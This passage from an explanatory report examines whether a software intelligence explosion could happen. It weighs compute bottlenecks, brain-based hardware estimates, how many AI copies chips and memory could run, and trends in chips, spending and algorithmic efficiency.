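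The factory studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers more intelligent or faster at thinking. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that a company's pace of progress would increase sixfold if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. That is about as much as *r* = −0.4 allows for unlimited labour of any quality. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a brilliant researcher may well see which experiment to run when a thousand average ones would not. A supporter of the formula can count the brilliant researcher as a very large amount of ordinary labour, so that the ceiling still applies.

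Davidson finds the low ceilings on how fast algorithms can improve implausible in themselves. He asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers started work today on the existing chips. They could run smaller experiments, improve every part of the software and think of better ideas to test. He concludes that a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible and one below thirty times is rather unlikely. Conversations with AI researchers informed this judgement, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could still maintain that the ceiling is low.

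The formula also treats research as a single process in which a shortage of one input limits all progress. Davidson thinks there may be several ways to improve AI, some of which use little compute. For instance, researchers might write software that helps an existing model use tools more effectively. Compute would be a hard limit only if it constrained all of these methods. But the methods that use little compute would have to produce large enough gains, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the smaller inventions they tested contributed little.

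### Does an experiment have to be big?

Davidson's most direct reply is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments would therefore rise along with the number of researchers during a software intelligence explosion.

Defenders of the compute limit can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs, known as near-frontier experiments, tell researchers what they need to know. Whitfill and Wu write their number as

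$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

where the fraction is the compute available for research divided by the compute used to train the leading model. If the two amounts are equal, a company can afford one full-size experiment. The factor *x* measures how far it can shrink its experiments and still trust them. If a test at one thousandth of full size is informative enough, *x* is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand.

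Better algorithms do not change this number. They double the work each research chip can do, but they also make the leading model more capable for the same compute, so tests of a fixed size relative to that model still take the same share of the chips. This version of the argument also avoids the problem posed by the history of raw compute, because training runs have grown along with the stock of chips, so *E* has not risen a millionfold.

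AI developers have reason to run large experiments, because small ones can mislead them about what works at scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other innovations can look useless until models are large enough. Training a model to reason at length before it answers would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but it became very important for later, much larger models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may overlook this kind of invention if they cannot test it at large scale.

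Davidson doubts that experiments have to be so large, because researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller ones. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, *x* would rise, and so would *E*. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. The Transformer also offers some support, since it was clearly better than the LSTM even in Gundlach's smallest tests. A small experiment would have picked the right design, though it would not have shown how large the advantage would become.

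Davidson also argues that the past ten years are evidence against near-frontier experiments being the bottleneck. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer of these experiments than before. If they had been the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it did not.

This is a good argument against a strict limit but a weaker one against a partial limit. The number of researchers grew over the same decade and may have made up for the lost experiments. A single company may not have lost any experiments either, because if it spent a hundred times as much on its largest training run, it could also have spent a hundred times as much on experiments. Data from inside the companies could help settle the matter, but the available figures are poor. Whitfill and Wu fitted both versions to estimates for four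 AI companies and found that raw compute was a substitute for researchers, while near-frontier experiments were a complement.

Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, call the evidence on compute mixed. Based on the limited data available, they think a software intelligence explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments have to grow this way.

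Even with more chips, researchers would still have to wait for one result before planning the next experiment. Chan and colleagues add that the usual formulas may fail for extremely large research workforces, citing the economist Phil Trammell's work on how far research can run in parallel.

### How likely is an explosion anyway?

Davidson concludes that *r* for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He argues that in that range, the shortage of compute would matter little while research labour grew up to a thousandfold, but would matter a lot once it had grown 100,000-fold. In the table, the effect seems to start somewhat earlier, since a thousand times the labour makes research 32 times as fast as today if *r* is 0 but only 10 times as fast if *r* is −0.2.

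He estimates a 10 to 40% chance that a software intelligence explosion will happen despite any shortage of compute. For this estimate, he defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without additional hardware. Effective training compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so with the hardware fixed, the whole increase would have to come from better software.

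In its later article, Epoch AI expects compute bottlenecks to be strong but still gives about a 15% chance to the same amount of software progress in a year. The two sides therefore disagree less in their forecasts than in their arguments. In a 2026 note published by METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham also write that they do not find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

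The research speed needed to meet Davidson's definition depends on how fast algorithms improve now. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress makes training about ten times as efficient each year, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. At ten times a year, a 100,000-fold increase is five years' progress, so research would have to average five times its present pace. Research could just reach that speed even at *r* = −0.4, but it probably couldn't keep it up as new ideas became harder to find. An older estimate puts progress at three times a year. At that rate, the same increase is more than ten years' progress, and research could not meet the definition at *r* = −0.4. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, and research on fixed hardware would start from a slower pace.

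## How much hardware a human-level system needs, and how many copies could run

In the arguments over compute bottlenecks, the hypothetical workforce of artificial researchers is a thousand or even a million times as large as the human one. Whether a company could run that many depends on how much hardware each one needs. For most of the field's history nobody had a capable AI to measure, so people based their estimates on the human brain.

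### Estimates from the brain

One way to estimate the computing power needed is to count the signals that pass between the brain's neurons. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) starts from about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal holds perhaps 5 bits of information. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which Bostrom rounds to 10^17 operations a second. He thinks the true requirement cannot be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise.

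Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, nervous tissue whose function engineers already knew how to reproduce. He took the computing a robot needs to find edges in a camera image and scaled it up from the retina to the whole brain, which gave 10^14 operations a second, a thousandth of Bostrom's figure. For storage, he allowed one byte for each of some 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes.

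*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the hardware needed to copy a particular person's brain in software at different levels of detail. A network of simplified neurons would need about 10^18 operations a second and 10,000 terabytes of memory. Modelling how electrical signals travel along each neuron's branches would raise the requirement to 10^22 operations a second, and adding the cells' metabolism would raise it to 10^25.

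Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) compares four methods of estimating the answer. The first estimates the computation needed to reproduce what neurons and synapses do, and gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. The second scales up from artificial systems that match a part of the brain, as Moravec had done, and the third considers how much information neurons can send one another. The fourth calculates an upper limit of about 10^21 operations a second from the brain's power use, about 20 watts, and the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

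The table converts these figures into H100 chips, each running at its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. The last column shows how many copies could run at once on the world's stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents if arithmetic speed were the only limit.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Storage | H100s per copy | Copies on 20 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 | 100 TB | 0.1 | 200 million |
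| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | – | 1 | 20 million |
| Bostrom, from signals | 10^17 | 500 TB, at one byte per synapse | 100 | 200,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, simplified neurons | 10^18 | 10,000 TB | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^22 | 10,000 TB | 10 million | 2 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10^25 | 1,000,000 TB | 10 billion | 0 |

The largest figure is a hundred billion times the smallest, mostly because people disagree about how much of what happens in a brain matters to thinking. Copying a brain without understanding it means reproducing every detail that might matter, down to the chemistry if necessary. Someone who knows what a patch of brain tissue does can write a program that does the same job but needs less computation, as engineers had done for the retina. Moravec's figure works out at only 1,000 operations a second for each neuron,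 which Bostrom says a builder could reach only by replacing whole groups of a thousand neurons with efficient substitutes. Smaller choices also change the figures, and tracking the timing of signals to one millisecond instead of ten would raise Bostrom's own count tenfold.

Bostrom expected the retina to be, if anything, less wasteful than the rest of the brain, because evolution has probably optimised a simple task like edge detection further than it has optimised higher thought. But he warned that builders might find the shortcuts only after they had a working human-level AI. The first system would then need hardware near the top of the range, and its successors would quickly need less, much as Loosemore and Goertzel expected.

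Anyone with a modest budget can rent between one and a hundred H100s. If Moravec, Carlsmith or Bostrom is roughly right about how much computing power a human-level system needs, a lack of it no longer prevents people from running one. But if thinking depends on the electrical detail of each neuron, running two copies would take all the computing power in the world.

### What current models use

The arithmetic done by today's capable AI systems is easy to count. For each token, a word or piece of a word, a model does one multiplication and one addition for every weight it uses. Many models use only some of their weights, called the active weights, for any one token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active. At 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as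 the slowest speed that users find acceptable, the active weights require about 2 × 10^12 operations a second. Taking 8,000 tokens of earlier text into account for each new token roughly doubles that.

The total is about a twentieth of Moravec's figure, which is the lowest in the table. The total for a model with ten times as many active weights would still be below Moravec's figure.

Such models do not yet match people at everything. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group tried six leading models on its own work tasks in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. Kimi K2.6 is also weaker than the leading models, which are probably larger. So the comparison does not show how much hardware a human-level researcher would need, since it might take a bigger model or a great many tokens of reasoning for each useful idea. But the comparison does make the upper rows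 of the table look more relevant to AI than the lower ones, because developers have made a lot of progress without simulating any neurons in detail.

A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second, their brain has performed about 10^24 operations. Training a model with 100 billion active weights on 30 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations, about 18 times as many. On that estimate, present AI takes less computation to run than a human brain but more to train.

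### Why fast memory runs out before storage

Bostrom thought that speed would be a bigger obstacle than memory. A synapse probably stores about one byte, and almost certainly less than 100, but it handles a hundred signals a second. Computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for each operation they could perform per second, so a machine fast enough to imitate the brain would have more than enough memory.

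AI chips have broken that pattern. An H100 has less than a ten-thousandth of a byte of working memory for each operation per second. A hundred H100s could do Bostrom's 10^17 operations per second, but storing one byte for each of his 5 × 10^14 synapses would take more than 6,000. If the system also had to read a synapse's byte each time that synapse carried a signal, it would need about 15,000 H100s to supply the memory bandwidth, 150 times as many as the operations alone require.

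Long-term storage is much less of a constraint. Bostrom's 500 terabytes would fit on 500 one-terabyte laptop drives. The weights of Kimi K2.6, at half a byte each, take up 500 gigabytes, or half a drive. Thirty trillion tokens of training text, at about four bytes a token, would fill about 120 drives, which cost very little compared with the thousands of chips that process the text.

A model cannot run from a drive, however, because it has to read its weights again for every token. For a model with 100 billion active weights at one byte each, reading 100 gigabytes at the H100's 3.35 terabytes a second takes 0.03 seconds, so a single user gets about 33 tokens a second. (The weights are slightly too big for one H100, but two chips could each read half of them at the same time, giving the user up to 67 tokens a second.) The arithmetic for one token would take a single chip 0.0002 seconds, so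 its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Companies avoid this waste by batching, which means serving many users with each reading of the weights. In the example, about 150 users could share a reading before the arithmetic took longer than the reading.

Batching makes each user's copy slower. In November 2026 MLCommons, a consortium that runs standard speed tests, published results for a rack of 72 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the rack generated 48,929 tokens a second when it handled 1,536 requests at once, or 32 for each user. The same kind of machine handling five requests generated 804 a second, or 161 for each user. The larger batch produced 61 times as much text in total, but each user's text came at a fifth of the speed. A company that ran artificial researchers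 would have to choose between many slow copies and a few fast ones, and a fast copy is worth more when one discovery depends on another.

The users in a batch share the model's weights, but each has a separate context. A context is the material the model is working with in one session, such as a conversation or the files of a program. To avoid processing the whole context again for every new token, the system stores intermediate results for each earlier token in memory, called the KV cache, and reads them back each time. On Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs 280 megabytes of cache for a context of 8,000 tokens, which is small beside its 500 gigabytes of weights. At the same rate, a context of 262,000 tokens takes about 9 gigabytes. With 55 users at that length, the chips read about as much cache as weights for each round of tokens. Each further user adds another 9 gigabytes that the memory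 must hold and the chips must read every round.

Artificial researchers would probably have long contexts, as AI agents already do. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, more than 85% of the tokens that agents use come from text the model has processed before, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. A call-centre consultancy put the share at 96% in its own agents' logs. Reusing this text takes little computation, but the saved results of processing it have to be stored where the chip can access them.

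Engineers can ease the shortage by moving the stored context of long sessions to ordinary computer memory or solid-state drives, which are slower. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes systems that do this. The context can stay off the chip while an agent waits for a program to finish. Bringing 9 gigabytes back through a 400-gigabit network card takes about 0.2 seconds, which is acceptable once per task but far too slow to repeat for every token.

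The economics of Amazon's Trainium3 chip suggest how much memory bandwidth matters. The chip has only about 17% of the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GB300 but about 60% of its memory bandwidth, and SemiAnalysis estimates that it costs about 30% as much to own and run. *Собственный ИИ-ускоритель Amazon Trainium3 обошёл Nvidia по экономике генерации токенов* (2026), from the technology site iXBT, reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that a company selling text from one Chinese model would have a margin of 73.5% with Trainium3 and 53% with the GB300. The estimate covers only that model at one speed. In some cases Trainium3 does worse at processing prompts, which depends on arithmetic speed.

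*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the ratio of arithmetic to memory a system needs varies widely by task, for example between a chatbot and an agent that operates a computer. The number of artificial researchers a cluster can run therefore depends partly on what they are doing.

### From one training run to a million copies

Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running. To process a token, the model performs two operations per active weight. In training, it then works backwards to find out how each weight should change, which takes about four more. If *N* is the number of active weights and *D* the number of training tokens,

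$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6ND \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{\text{running}} \approx 2N \text{ per token}$$

When training ends, the same chips can spend the same length of time running the model. They can then process 6*ND*/2*N* = 3*D* tokens. If the training took *T* seconds and each copy writes *s* tokens a second, the number of copies is

$$\text{copies} \approx \frac{3D}{T\,s}$$

If a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days, the same chips could produce 90 trillion tokens over the next 90 days, or 11.6 million a second. At ten tokens a second per copy, which is close to one guess at the speed of human thought, that is enough for nearly 1.2 million copies running continuously.

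In this formula, the number of copies does not depend on the size of the model. A model ten times as large would need ten times as many chips to train in the same 90 days, and those chips could then run the same number of copies. Training on more text does raise the number, because finishing in 90 days then takes more chips.

The formula assumes that running copies uses the chips' arithmetic as efficiently as training does, and it ignores memory. With 100 billion active weights, the training run would occupy about 10,000 H100s at a quarter of their peak speed. To reach the formula's total, each chip would have to run about 116 copies, or about 930 per eight-chip server. If the weights take up 100 of the server's 640 gigabytes, and each token of context needs as much memory as in Kimi K2.6, a server has room for about 1,900 copies with contexts of 8,000 tokens, which is more than enough. With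 128,000 tokens it has room for only 120, so the whole cluster could hold about 150,000 copies. With 262,000 tokens the cluster could hold about 74,000.

These numbers are on the high side in one respect. A model with many inactive weights, like Kimi K2.6, has to keep them all in memory because different users' tokens use different weights. But moving idle contexts off the chips would make room for more copies.

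Real machines also fall short of their specifications. Epoch AI modeled how fast chips should run Kimi and compared the predictions with 111 test runs of the previous version of Kimi, which appears to have the same design. The predictions overestimated speed fivefold on average, though by less for the largest runs. To match the tests, Epoch AI had to assume that chips achieve about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, and lose another 5 milliseconds at each step. Part of the bandwidth shortfall reflects time that the chips spend exchanging data.

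Two techniques recover part of the loss, and Epoch AI's estimates include both. When a chip is generating tokens for one group of users, it can use the time it spends waiting for data from memory to do the arithmetic for the next group's prompts. A small, fast model can also predict several tokens ahead, and the large model can then check them all while reading its weights only once. Epoch AI estimates that predicting ahead raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

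### What the world's newest chips could serve

Epoch AI applied the corrected model to all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The table shows how many tokens they could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, and how many users they could serve at 35 tokens a second each.

| Prompt length, for each 1,000 tokens written | Tokens written per second | Users at 35 tokens a second |
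|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | about 14 million |

Longer prompts cut the output of the same chips by a factor of 40. The chips have to process more text for every token they generate, and the work of comparing each prompt token with all the earlier ones grows with the square of the prompt's length. With the longest prompts, each chip generates about 150 tokens a second, enough for 15 copies at ten tokens a second. That is far below the 116 copies per chip in the simple calculation, even though these chips are newer than the H100 assumed there and Kimi has only a third as many active weights.

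The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI assumes that the chips process the whole prompt again for every 1,000 tokens they write, but agents mostly reuse stored results from processing earlier text. This shifts the limit from arithmetic towards memory.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Li, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips on memory and the links between chips as well as on FLOP/s. In the standard task, as iXBT describes it in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the model has 262,000 tokens of stored context and processes about 1,000 new ones for each request. On this task one GB300 does the work of eight H200s, the chips of the previous generation, though its lead in ordinary arithmetic is much smaller.

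Nvidia reports an even larger gap. It says that in an Artificial Analysis test that replays recorded programming sessions, GB300 machines ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s did. Nvidia chose the comparison and measured by power instead of by chip, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But both mean that a count of H100-equivalents, which is based on arithmetic speed, understates how many agents the newest chips can run.

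The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference reflects Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300 and provided about 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the arithmetic. Epoch AI puts the growth for agents between 4.2-fold and 5.1-fold with 90% confidence, as iXBT reports, and expects it to slow. The next generation, Vera Rubin, should serve only about 2.2 times as many agents per chip as the GB300. The index is an estimate of what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a newer model, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

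Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run at once at the end of 2027. They started with forecasts of shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips, from 2025 through 2027, because its supply limits AI chip production. From this they calculated how many chips the industry could make and how many agents each could run. With today's most capable models, the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents. Because agents work nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Some of these chips could enter service later if data centre construction is delayed.

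Fast memory limits how many copies can run because it limits both how many contexts each chip can hold and how many chips factories can make. The memory shortage may last, since Tom's Hardware reports that the memory maker Micron expects supplies to tighten in 2027 and 2028.

The copies would also have to compete with other users for the chips. Google said in 2026 that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and one estimate for all providers comes to about 5 billion. Most of those tokens are input to the models rather than output. Epoch AI calculates that if Google's users send eight tokens for every one they receive, its models generate only about 130 million a second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could have handled all the world's traffic with a model like Kimi if the prompts were short or medium-length.

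Heavy use by programmers could push demand for tokens above what the chips can supply. Epoch AI based its estimate on reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens and that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as intensively, models would have to write between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. With the longest prompts, the chips could supply only 500 million. Epoch AI also found that the number of tokens people use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. It concluded in May 2026 that a "compute crunch" was likely near, in which the largest models become more expensive and everyday users move to smaller ones.

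Both growth rates are uncertain guides, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the extra traffic goes to small, cheap models, and because falling prices have encouraged some of the growth. But some of the demand already comes from AI research. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of the coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers, at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

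No single developer could use the whole world's supply, because much of it is outside the leading laboratories, as Epoch AI notes. For a software intelligence explosion inside one company, the calculation for a single cluster is the better guide, but it doesn't establish how many copies equal one researcher. An Apple engineer who spent the full $300 on Kimi K2.6 would get about 25 million written tokens a day, which is the output of 29 copies running at ten tokens a second. If an artificial researcher needed that much, a cluster with room for 150,000 copies would hold about 5,000 researchers, and a company that already employed 1,000 people in research would multiply its research workforce by about six. If a single copy were as good as a person and short contexts were enough, the same cluster would multiply that workforce by more than a thousand.

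## What the doubling trends in computing show

A count of how many artificial researchers can run on a company's chips soon goes out of date, because companies keep buying chips and the chips keep improving. This growth combines several trends that are often grouped together as Moore's law but run at very different speeds. The computing power a dollar buys takes more than a year and a half to double, while the capacity of the largest data centre has been doubling every seven months.

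### Better chips

Strictly speaking, Moore's law is about the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that the number on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. AI chips have roughly kept to that pace. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 15 billion transistors and its B200 of 2024 had 208 billion, a doubling every 2.1 years. However, the B200 is two pieces of silicon joined together, and the number of transistors on a single piece doubled about every 2.9 years.

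Extra transistors let a chip do more arithmetic. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that speed in 16-bit arithmetic has grown by 36% a year, partly because engineers now design chips for AI. Chips have gained further speed by using shorter, less precise numbers. There is little room left to shorten them, because Nvidia's newest chips already use four-bit numbers.

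For running many copies of an AI, performance per dollar matters more than the speed of one chip. Epoch AI divided the computing power of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Between 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. It hardly improved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Three years with one big jump are a weak basis for a trend, but a longer comparison gives the same result. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

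These prices include the seller's profit. Google gets about 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar from its own TPU v6e chips as buyers get from Nvidia's GB300, in large part because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. If competition cut that margin, performance per dollar would make a one-time jump without any technical advance.

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. The P100 had 16 gigabytes of working memory and could read 0.73 terabytes a second, while the GB300 has 288 gigabytes and reads 8 terabytes a second. Over nine years, capacity grew 18-fold and bandwidth 11-fold, while computing performance grew 200-fold. Bandwidth grew by an average of 30% a year, close to the 28% on a teaching page from Stanford.

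Chip designers have recently been correcting the imbalance. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips is growing 4.1-fold a year and their arithmetic speed 3.4-fold. The correction is expensive. Memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and its price increased sharply in early 2026.

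The price of long-term storage has fallen even more slowly. The online backup company Backblaze paid about 11 cents a gigabyte for hard drives in 2009 and about 1.4 cents in 2022, so the price halved every four to five years. This matters little for AI, which needs few drives.

### More money

Companies have also bought far more chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is weak. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026, and a lull between chip generations is hard to distinguish from a slowdown. By contrast, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters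 of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's sales figures show how much of the growth in AI computing power came from higher spending and how much from better chips. Buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, nearly 16 times as much after inflation. Each dollar bought 2.5 times as much computing power, so the total rose about 40-fold. Spending doubled four times while performance per dollar doubled 1.3 times, so three quarters of the growth came from spending. In 2025, however, performance per dollar rose faster than spending, by about 80% compared with about 56%.

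*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines grew about 2.5-fold a year, because each year they had 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. The faster chips also cost more. Hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar improved by only about 30% a year.

Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has grown faster than chip sales. That capacity was about 80,000 H100-equivalents at the start and has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the record holder by November 2026, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The record for power use has doubled more slowly, every ten months. Computing capacity therefore grew 3.3-fold a year and power use 2.3-fold, so computing per watt rose about 43% a year.

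The sites companies are now building imply slower growth. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would make the doubling time about 11 months. The record for power in November 2026 was 1,037 megawatts, at a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in May 2028, a doubling time of 16 months. A larger site may still turn up, because Epoch AI's list covers only about 44% of the world's AI computing power.

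The largest training runs have grown fastest. By outside estimates, they have grown fivefold a year since 2020, because developers use more and better chips and train for longer. The world's computing power grows about 2.6-fold a year, so the largest run's share of it nearly doubles each year, which cannot go on for long.

### Cheaper results from the same hardware

Algorithms have improved faster than chips. Most estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency lie between threefold and tenfold, compared with about 1.5-fold for computing power per dollar. The price of using AI reflects both gains. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected past and present prices for running AI models on standard tests and found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at open models, which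 many companies can sell at competitive prices, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. They estimated that better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall in price each year.

David Roodman and Lynette Bye estimated for Epoch AI in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Better chips would account for a factor of about 1.5, and algorithms, smaller models and lower profit margins together for the remaining factor of almost nine. The rate depends heavily on which ability one tracks, and Epoch AI has found price falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year for different levels of performance.

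A falling price shows how quickly developers make an existing ability cheaper, for example by training a small model on a large model's answers, but not how quickly they reach new abilities. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced tests came from using more expensive models.

### How long a thousandfold increase takes

If a quantity doubles every *D* years, the time it needs to grow a thousandfold is

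$$T = D \log_2 1000 \approx 10D$$

because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. The table applies this to each trend.

| Trend | Change per year | Doubling or halving time | Time for a thousandfold change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth of one chip | 1.3-fold | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| 16-bit speed of one chip | 1.36-fold | 2.3 years | 22 years |
| Transistors in one AI chip | 1.4-fold | 2.1 years | 21 years |
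| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| Power use of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold | 10 months | 8.3 years |
| AI computing power sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | 7 months | 5.8 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | 3- to 10-fold | 4 to 8 months | 3 to 6 years |
| Price of a given test score | falls 5- to 13-fold | 3 to 5 months | 2.7 to 4.3 years |

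Suppose an intelligence explosion multiplied effective compute a thousandfold in one year. At the present rate, hardware would contribute a factor of about 2.5, so software would have to contribute a factor of 400. That equals 2.6 years of normal progress if algorithms now become ten times as efficient each year, or about five and a half years if they become three times as efficient. In either case, a one-year explosion would have to come mostly from software, unless AI greatly sped up chip production.

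A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so the large sites that open in the next twelve months are already under construction.

Over a decade, hardware matters much more. Ten years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply the computing power sold each quarter by about 9,500. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year, more than half of the doublings would have to come from higher spending. Annual spending on AI chips would have to rise about 180-fold, from about $240 billion at the late 2025 rate to more than $40 trillion, which exceeds the present output of the American economy. Unless AI had made the economy far larger by then, growth in chip sales would have to slow well before the decade was over.

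Even with no increase in spending, ten years of better chips would multiply the computing power a dollar buys by 54, so a machine that costs $1 billion today would cost about $19 million. This supports Loosemore and Goertzel's claim that an expensive first system would delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it, although on these figures the delay could last years.

### Why steady doubling is not an explosion

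In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten argued on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that exponential growth need not lead to an explosion. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but it doesn't make anyone suddenly rich. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades and had improved some ten-billion-fold. This changed the world gradually, because each further doubling did less for the things people care about, such as health.

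Felten's example from AI was chess. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player who is 100 points ahead should score about 64% against the weaker one. For more than thirty years, the best programs gained Elo points at a nearly constant rate, although both the hardware and the algorithms were improving exponentially. If designing better machines is like this, a machine's skill as a designer grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence, *I*:

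$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\log I$$

Intelligence then grows roughly as *t* log *t*, only slightly faster than linearly. If the pace of improvement were proportional to *I*, intelligence would grow exponentially, with a constant doubling time. The doubling time would shrink, as in an explosion, only if the pace rose faster than *I*, for instance in proportion to *I*².

Felten found strongly diminishing returns very plausible but accepted that nobody knows which case applies. His argument succeeds against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It is weaker as evidence that one won't happen, because whether progress looks slow depends on the scale used to measure it. Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains points steadily improves its odds exponentially.

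Today's AI models show a similar pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen by 14 points a year in a nearly straight line since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, while training compute grew exponentially. But a point on the index has no fixed practical value either, and over the same period AI went from writing little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

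The hardware trends show no sign of an explosion. An explosion would require the doubling time for computing power sold each quarter to shrink, but it lengthened from under five months in 2023 to nine months afterwards. The trends give little evidence of what would happen if AI took over the research, because until recently people did nearly all of it.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of hardware have been accurate. In 1998 Bostrom estimated that human-level intelligence would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. He calculated that if Moore's law held, computers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper figure between 2015 and 2024. The fastest supercomputers passed them in 2005 and 2018. No human-level AI appeared in either year, because nobody had the software needed.

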